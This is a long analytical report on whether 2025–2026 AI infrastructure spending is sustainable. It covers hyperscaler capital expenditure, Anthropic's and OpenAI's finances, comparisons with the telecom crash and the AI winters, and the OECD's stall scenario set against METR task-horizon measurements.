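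The greatest weakness is that revenue depends on a small number of heavy users. According to Kharazian, 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. Most of these heavy users are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, so a fall in start-up funding could make many of them cut back together. If the top 1% halved their spending, revenue from the whole group would fall by 40%, and the other 99% would have to triple theirs to make up the loss. Spending per employee among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August 2026, which Ramp thought might partly reflect summer holidays, but by October it had risen well above its July level. Customer support is the best sign that demand is spreading to other work. Its share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects much of that work to go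 to cheaper models.

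## The AI spending boom of 2025 and 2026 and who pays for it

AI revenue may depend on a few heavy users, but the companies building data centres are spending as if that revenue will keep multiplying. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure. That was 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) and not far below the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024.

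The table includes each company's *free cash flow*, which is the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Meta's cash flow figure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) and the rest of the table from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
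|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $220bn | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195–205bn | –$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $170bn | positive |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn | –$2.1bn |
| Total | $210bn | $720–740bn | |

Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

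All this building has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the latest twelve months, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion.

The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a combined $1 trillion. S&P Global Ratings, which assesses borrowers' ability to repay, expects more than $1.3 trillion from a group that also includes Oracle and SpaceX. It expects the six companies' combined free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

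### How much revenue would pay for it

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, instead of deducting the whole price from their profit when they buy it. Accountants call this depreciation. Alphabet deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent, so its operating income rose by 30% even as its free cash flow turned negative (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation will catch up with spending over the next few years, whether or not revenue from customers grows enough to cover it.

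Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and write it off evenly over five years:

*$730 billion ÷ 5 = $146 billion a year*

Customers would have to pay that much before the companies covered electricity and staff or made any profit. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would build about 24 GW of data centres. Electricity to run them at full load would cost about another $24 billion a year at the wholesale prices of early 2026. These figures cover only one year's building. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, depreciation will rise by another $200 billion a year.

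The calculation is crude, because some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and about a third of its third-quarter spending was outside Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Meta and Google also use many of their chips to improve their own advertising and search, so some of the return appears as advertising revenue. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, but its costs rose 68% and its operating income fell 37% (Meta, 2026).

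A five-year lifespan is also too short for buildings and may be too long for chips. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the $730 billion is split the same way and the buildings are assumed to last 20 years, the yearly cost falls to about $92 billion. It would rise to about $171 billion if the servers became obsolete after three years.

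Current AI revenue is lower than most of these figures. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, estimates that revenue was running at $40 billion a year for OpenAI in July 2026 and $80 billion a year for Anthropic by the end of October. Only part of that $120 billion goes to the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. If OpenAI spends a similar share, the two companies pay data centre owners about $70 billion a year, about half of the $146 billion.

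The cloud companies' own accounts look better. AWS sales grew by 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion (财联社, *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026), and Google Cloud doubled to about $31 billion (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate. Some of the increase came from ordinary cloud services and from Google's sales of its own chips, and all of it has running costs. But it suggests that the companies' spending in 2024 and 2025, which was much smaller than it is now, is earning a return. Most of the data centres they are paying for now have not earned anything yet.

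### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances in late 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

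Anthropic's operating costs grew faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than computing power on its long ones. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that the extra short-term computing cost about $5 billion. The operating costs also include a noncash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion. The net loss was much larger, $23.3 billion, mostly because the company's convertible notes (debt that investors can exchange for shares) had risen in value.

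Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, most of them for computing, are more worrying than the quarterly loss. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay that much even if growth stops. Another $378 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. If computing still takes 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need revenue of about $200 billion a year to cover those payments, two and a half times its October rate.

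Anthropic could reach that level within a year at its recent pace, and it has more than a year to do so. But its costs are much more predictable than its revenue. It has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much computing power it uses. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that its customers mostly pay for the tokens they use and less often through subscriptions. Many of them could therefore cut their spending quickly. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

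OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its operating loss grew from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, TechSpot reported. In the first quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and grew faster during the summer. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. The $73 billion of cash and securities it held in the spring would last about 16 months at that rate.

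Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had agreed to computing deals worth $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than four times its annualized revenue in July 2026. OpenAI depends on investors to pay the difference, and they seem to have become more cautious. According to 吕, OpenAI has reportedly lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

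### Where the money comes from

Until recently the largest technology companies could build data centres with the cash from advertising, software and online shopping. Microsoft still can, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects its free cash flow to stay positive until at least mid-2027. Alphabet had to raise money in the third quarter, issuing $28.7 billion of bonds and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, whereas a year earlier it had bought back shares. It raised considerably more than its $9.1 billion shortfall, part of which came from temporary costs such as building up a stock of chips to sell.

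Companies can also pay for a data centre without buying it. Typically, investors set up a separate company that borrows money, builds the site and leases it to a technology company. Much of the lending is *private credit*, loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Meta, for instance, will put up only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Texas and Louisiana, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. These arrangements keep some of the early cost out of a company's capital expenditure, so the $210 billion understates what the four companies will eventually have to pay for construction.

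Smaller developers need other companies' credit to borrow. Forkast, a news site, reports that a special-purpose company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, backs the debt, so lenders rely more on Broadcom's finances than on Anthropic's. In another deal, with a seven-month-old start-up called Volta, J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if its client does not.

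Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic money as Amazon delivers computing power. The chipmaker AMD is committing up to $5 billion as part of a deal to supply Anthropic with 2 GW of chips from 2027.

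Critics call such deals circular. If a chipmaker gives a developer $5 billion and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, sales rise by $5 billion without any user paying for anything. But the circular part of the AMD deal seems small. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, 2 GW would cost about $52 billion, ten times AMD's investment. Amazon's $8 billion is also less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter alone. Suppliers' money can help a developer start growing, but most of the later payments have to come from customers and other investors.

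These stakes also distort the suppliers' profits. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. 정 (2026) reports in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* that a year later, losses on stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX reduced Alphabet's profit. A fall in the value of AI developers would therefore show up in their suppliers' accounts.

### The argument that AI investment is a bubble

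In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue AI companies would need to justify their purchases of chips. Nvidia was on course to sell about $150 billion of chips a year. Cahn doubled this to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as buildings and energy, and doubled it again because the companies renting the chips need a profit margin. The result was $600 billion a year. Even on generous assumptions, he could find only about $100 billion of AI revenue.

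The same method now gives $2.1 trillion, which is four times Nvidia's annualized revenue of $520 billion, based on the roughly $130 billion it expects this quarter. The gap between the method's total and AI revenue has grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of that total. OpenAI's revenue in late 2024, about $6 billion a year, was 1% of Cahn's $600 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about 6% of the new total. Cahn's method also exaggerates the problem, because it compares one year of revenue with the full cost of chips that will work for several years. Spread over five years, the $2.1 trillion becomes about $420 billion a year, although each further year of chip purchases adds a similar amount.

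Public institutions have worried more about how a fall in share prices would affect the financial system. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. In December it added that about half of the expected spending on AI infrastructure over five years would need outside finance, mostly debt. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said in October 2025 that the boom might end in a bust like the dot-com crash. He thought a wider financial crisis was less likely, because companies had not paid for the boom with debt.

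Alphabet's long-term debt rose by about 479% in a year, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Alphabet can easily afford to borrow, but the newer companies that build data centres for AI developers have no advertising income to repay their loans with if AI revenue falls short of expectations.

The companies reply that they can't build fast enough. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is growing faster than it has in nearly five years, and its operating income was 39% of sales in the third quarter, up from about 35% a year earlier. Customers have signed contracts for another $578 billion of AWS services, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft's equivalent figure is $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to its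 *FY27 Q1* results.

The rent on older chips rose in early 2026, and in the third quarter Anthropic was still paying extra for computing power at short notice. These prices are hard to square with a bubble. If companies had built too much, rents on older chips would be falling. The telecoms companies of the late 1990s, by contrast, laid far more cable than anyone was using.

The companies' reply also has a weakness, because a shortage at today's prices does not prove that customers would pay enough to cover the full cost. OpenAI sells its services at a loss, so investors pay for part of the demand. The price of tokens is falling even though chips are scarce, and some of the cloud companies' contracts are with developers that need to raise more money to pay for them. Investors have noticed these problems. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.64% the day after it reported that its cloud revenue had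 doubled, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

The demand is probably real, but investors may still be paying too much to meet it. Even if customers keep using every chip, the companies that bought the chips could earn less than they expected, and that alone could make lenders stop financing more chips.

### How one failure could spread

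If Anthropic missed a payment on the chips it leases, Broadcom would have to bear the loss or find another user for the chips, under the arrangement Forkast describes. Broadcom would then be less willing to back the next deal, and lenders would charge more for similar ones. Data-centre builders without a strong guarantor might not be able to borrow at all. Investors would also lower their valuations of AI developers, so the developers would raise less money from selling shares just as borrowing became harder.

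Trouble could also begin when a borrower needs to refinance a loan. For example, a company might borrow $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repay $1 billion a year. After three years it would still owe $5 billion, but if the chips lost a fifth of their original value each year, they would be worth only $4 billion. New lenders would hesitate to provide $5 billion unless the company had a reliable tenant. If it had to sell the chips instead, the sale would push down the price of used chips and reduce the value of the collateral behind other companies' loans.

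A lender's problems can affect even a developer that has paid all its bills. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its partners depend on outside finance to build the capacity they have promised. If credit tightens, that capacity could arrive late, cost more or be smaller than planned.

The shortage of chips makes a chain of failures less likely for now. If Anthropic gave up its leased chips today, other developers would probably rent them within weeks, and the lenders would lose little. If it did so after a few more years of building, the chips could sit unused, and the outstanding loans would be much larger.

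### What companies could cancel

Some of the largest commitments are less binding than they appear. Anthropic's deal for computing power at SpaceX's Colossus sites runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). About $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments depends on conditions such as permits and partners' financing, or comes with a right to withdraw before the deal takes effect. OpenAI, as Friar explained, commits capital in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible, so it may leave much of the $1.4 trillion unspent.

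The cloud companies have tied up more of their money. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, which is more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these commitments stretch past 2031. Microsoft may have more room to cut, because a company can stop ordering chips within months but can't easily abandon a half-finished building. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, and a year earlier the share was half.

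The four largest companies could keep building even if nobody would lend to them. Over the year to September 2026, their operations brought in $62 billion more than they spent on property and equipment, so they could roughly repeat that year's spending from their own cash. But without borrowing, they could not spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless their operating cash flow rose by a very large amount. Amazon would have to cut its $220 billion budget by about a quarter to match the cash it earned over the past year. OpenAI would have to cut much more deeply, because it expects to spend more than it earns until at least 2030.

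## The telecoms crash and the AI winters: what followed earlier falls in investment

Investors have abandoned fast-growing technologies before. In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build networks for the internet, and most of the new capacity was idle when the money ran out. Some leading AI laboratories lost funding in the 1970s, and AI research as a whole lost much of its funding in the late 1980s. Internet traffic kept growing through the telecoms crash, but the kind of AI that attracted investors in the 1980s never recovered.

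### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s most of the telecoms industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that this had been true only in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 traffic roughly doubled each year, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 12.5 a year.

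Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. The main American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled at that rate until the end of 2000, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month, enough to send each of 150 million American users five megabits a second, day and night. Actual traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month.

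The claim seems to have started with UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. In an email quoted by Mauch (2010), Odlyzko traces it to Mike O'Dell, a UUNET executive, through an April 1998 paper by the US Department of Commerce. According to Odlyzko, nearly all of the company's claims between 1998 and 2000 were about capacity, so people may have mistaken the growth of UUNET's network for the growth of its traffic. *Internet growth* notes that even Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

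Some operators also thought customers would fill any capacity they built. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to North America and announced that afternoon use had already reached nearly 90% of the new capacity. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The old link had held back some demand, but far less than the announcement suggested.

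### How capacity outran demand

Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the total length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment that sent many colours of light down one fibre multiplied each fibre's capacity by 100. Total capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Demand grew so much less than internet traffic because the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Over four years those rates give:

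*0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4*

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even the new networks would have been too small. The companies' plans would have been reasonable if the claim had been true, but hardly anyone had checked it.

Carriers laid more than $90 billion of fibre in four years, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 2.6% of it was in use, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* The carriers objected that fibre with no equipment attached should not count as supply. The objection had some merit, but the prices of working lines were collapsing too. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

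By July 2002 the telecoms industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and nearly 500,000 American jobs in two years, and by some estimates it owed almost $1 trillion. These figures come from *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (Powell, 2002), testimony to the US Senate by the head of the Federal Communications Commission. Powell also counted 23 bankruptcies among fixed-line and fixed-wireless companies since November 2001. Global Crossing, worth $50 billion in early 2000, collapsed in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, according to Caslon Analytics. In July WorldCom filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in history, AP reported. WorldCom had faked $3.8 billion of profits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing.

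The fall in investment hit equipment makers hardest, because carriers with so much idle capacity had little reason to order more equipment. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising while the companies that supplied the networks suffered a crash.

### What happened to traffic and prices

The table compares American backbone traffic with the price of internet transit, the service smaller networks buy from larger ones to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic up to 2000. The later traffic figures come from *Internet traffic*, an archived encyclopedia article, and the prices come from DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical and Projected*.

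| Year | Traffic in December (terabytes a month) | Transit price per megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | $1,200 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | $800 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | $675 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | $400 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | $200 |

Between 2000 and 2002 traffic quadrupled but the price fell by 70%. If revenue had followed the two figures exactly, it would have risen by only 19%:

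*4 × (200 ÷ 675) = 1.19*

Real contracts were more complicated, but the calculation shows how a carrier that had borrowed expecting revenue to grow with traffic could go bankrupt even as its network grew busier.

The crash had little visible effect on longer traffic records. Odlyzko's figures for ESnet, an American research network, imply that its traffic grew 84% a year in the ten years to June 2000 and 85% a year in the next seven. ESnet did not depend on private investors the way commercial carriers did, so its record alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the national figures up to 2002. Growth in American traffic later slowed to 50 or 60% a year, according to *From Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies (MINTS)*. A lack of capacity probably did not cause the slowdown, since transit prices were still falling. Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, found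 that growth was still slowing despite huge potential sources of new demand.

Powell reported that nearly all customers kept their service in each of the 23 bankruptcies. The fibre was still in the ground and could carry traffic for its next owner.

If capacity and demand were in balance in 1997, capacity was about 125 times demand by the end of 2001. Demand would have needed seven years to catch up if it doubled annually, or eleven years if it grew 55% a year, even if nobody added capacity. That fits the common claim, repeated by a network engineer in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, that the surplus lasted at least a decade.

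New services benefited from the low prices. YouTube launched in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, when transit cost $25 per megabit per second, about a fiftieth of the 1998 price. In 2026 the largest connections in the most competitive cities cost as little as $0.03, according to TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026). Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers had paid for much of the network these companies used, and many of those investors and suppliers lost their money.

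### The cuts of the 1970s

Histories of AI often describe a first "winter" between 1974 and 1980. They usually begin their account with a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for Britain's Science Research Council. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to combine them in a science of machine intelligence.

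The American cuts came instead from concern in Congress about military influence on universities. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding research without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders combined, with most of its money going to MIT and Stanford. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants.

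These decisions hurt a few famous laboratories more than the field as a whole. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than money or results, so the leading laboratories may still have declined. But research continued, and work at Stanford on programs that imitated human experts led to the next boom.

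### The collapse of expert systems

An *expert system* stores a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON, which began with 480 rules, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). DARPA had also returned to AI with a large programme in 1983, partly from fear of Japanese competition.

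Most companies could not repeat DEC's success. Their systems could not learn and failed on cases the rules did not cover, so staff had to keep rewriting the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Senator notes that even a system that worked might save little, because the task it automated could be a small part of the job, as diagnosis is for a doctor.

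The hardware makers Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo soon did the same work for much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. At the end of that year, DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle. It then shifted its computing funding towards supercomputers for numerical work.

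The machines lost their value, but some of the software remained useful. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and NASA built a rule system that drew on one start-up's work. The start-ups often outlasted the boom. Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, for example, stayed independent until the late 1990s.

Research continued too, often under other names. Researchers working on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. DARPA's speech recognition work went well, and a Carnegie Mellon project on self-driving vehicles laid foundations for later ones. AI funding and publications rose in South Korea.

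Investors and DARPA withdrew from expert systems largely because the systems had disappointed them, so this winter is weak evidence that a fall in funding can stall a technology that is still improving. More funding in 1990 might have brought about modern AI a little sooner. But neural networks took off after 2012 with the help of powerful graphics chips and vast amounts of text and images from the internet, which no AI research budget of 1990 could have bought.

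### How well the comparison fits AI today

AI companies do not have the carriers' most obvious problem, idle capacity. Almost all the fibre laid in the late 1990s was unused, whereas in 2026 AI companies are rationing use and paying high rents for chips. JANET's experience is a reason for some caution, though, because its operators could tell from a full link that they needed more capacity, but not how much. AI companies could also see use rise while revenue stays flat, as the carriers did, and Ramp's figures for October 2026 may be an early sign of this.

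A surplus of chips would leave much less behind than the surplus of fibre did. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment, and AI servers last only about five years. If demand took seven to eleven years to catch up, as it probably did with fibre, most of those servers would be scrap before anyone needed them. Their owners would lose more than fibre owners did. Researchers and start-ups would get a few years of cheap computing before someone had to buy new chips.

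The other $12 billion goes on land, buildings and utility works, which last much longer and are the closest equivalent to the fibre. Carriers got most of their extra capacity by attaching better equipment to their cables. A data centre's next owner could similarly install newer chips, though it might have to replace the cooling and power equipment first.

The largest buyers of chips are also much stronger financially than the carriers were. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta began the boom with large profits from other businesses. OpenAI and the newer data-centre builders look more like Global Crossing, because they need outside money to meet their commitments.

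Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom but thought a wider financial crisis less likely, because the AI boom did not depend on debt. That reason has weakened as borrowing has grown. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the telecoms boom and bust cannot be understood without considering changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law had encouraged many new companies to build almost identical networks. No similar law lies behind the AI boom, which is a reason not to expect AI to follow the same course.

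Senator, a computer scientist, describes three ways a technology boom can end. Disillusioned investors may leave, as they did with expert systems. Expectations may settle gradually at a realistic level. Or the technology may eventually justify the excitement, as the internet did. Senator thinks the last outcome is possible for language models, but cites NANDA's misleading 95% failure rate as a sign of trouble. A halt in model improvement would be a better sign of disillusionment, but models have improved faster since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024.

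If investment fell, the leading developers would find it harder to continue than neural-network researchers did in the 1990s, when a university salary and an ordinary computer were enough to make progress. Small-scale work on better algorithms could still continue that way, but the largest training runs need sites that cost tens of billions of dollars.

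## The OECD's stall scenario and models of slower computing growth

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a sharp fall in investment is one of several events that could stall AI progress before 2030. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. They took advice from people who wrote the International AI Safety Report, so the two reports are not independent.

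### Ways progress could stall

In the stall scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies have built them into more products, but the systems still invent facts and lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Larger models and more reasoning training could stop improving performance, with no new method to replace them. Developers could fail to get more computing power or data. Investors could withdraw, the public could resist the technology, or governments could halt development, deliberately or as a side effect of other policies. The slowdown scenario involves milder versions of the same causes.

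A technical limit could stop AI progress even if investment stayed high. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Nobody has found an equivalent barrier for AI, but one can't be ruled out, because the link between scale and capability is a pattern in past data that theory only partly explains.

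Hobbs and colleagues cite signs that scaling up models was already bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. Reasoning training may also help little outside mathematics and programming, and the compute used for it could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute to train its o3 model to reason as it had for o1, released four months earlier. By one estimate, reasoning training would use most of the available training compute by 2026, and after that could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

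Researchers have steadily found better algorithms for more than a decade, and larger scale should still bring some improvement, even if the gains are disappointing. A complete stall therefore requires several sources of progress to fail at once. A collapse in investment could cause that more easily than a technical limit on any one method, because it would reduce computing power, experiments and hiring at the same time.

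### What a task horizon measures

The OECD scenarios include figures for the length of task that AI will be able to complete in 2030, using a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

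A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though AI usually finishes them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a result that software can score. METR times people who are new to the task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

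### The stall scenario against the latest measurements

Hobbs and colleagues started from GPT-5's horizon. For the stall scenario, they assumed it would double once and then stop growing, which gives about four and a half hours for software tasks (they round down to four). In the slowdown scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the horizon reaches two days by mid-2030. They convert about 25 hours of work on science questions into one day, so they seem to be counting 24-hour days. Two days would then be at least 48 hours of human work, more than a working week.

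AI passed the stall scenario's figure before the OECD published the scenario. The analysis used information up to October 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a month later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), from The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

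| Model or scenario | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26 minutes |
| OECD stall scenario, 2030 | about 4 hours | about 52 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | about 40 hours | |
| OECD slowdown scenario, 2030 | at least 48 hours | |

The 40-hour figure is based on the assumptions of a standard working week and METR's usual 50% success rate. If this figure is right, AI has almost reached the slowdown scenario's 2030 level more than three years early.

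The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR had few long tasks when it tested Opus 4.6, and had estimated rather than measured how long people would need for many of them. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But 12 hours divided by 2.3 is still more than five hours, and both that result and the bottom of the confidence interval are above the stall scenario's figure.

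The doubling time is more reliable, because an error that affects all horizons equally does not change how fast they grow. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. However, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons probably reflects this, but the growth since GPT-5 comes from the harder part of the scale.

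The slowdown expected in 2026 has not happened either. In early 2026 the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* showed what would happen if time horizons went back to doubling every seven months by the end of the year, their average rate since 2019. Faisal's figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast. Reasoning training was also due to reach its compute limit in 2026, so either the limit came later than expected or other improvements made up for it.

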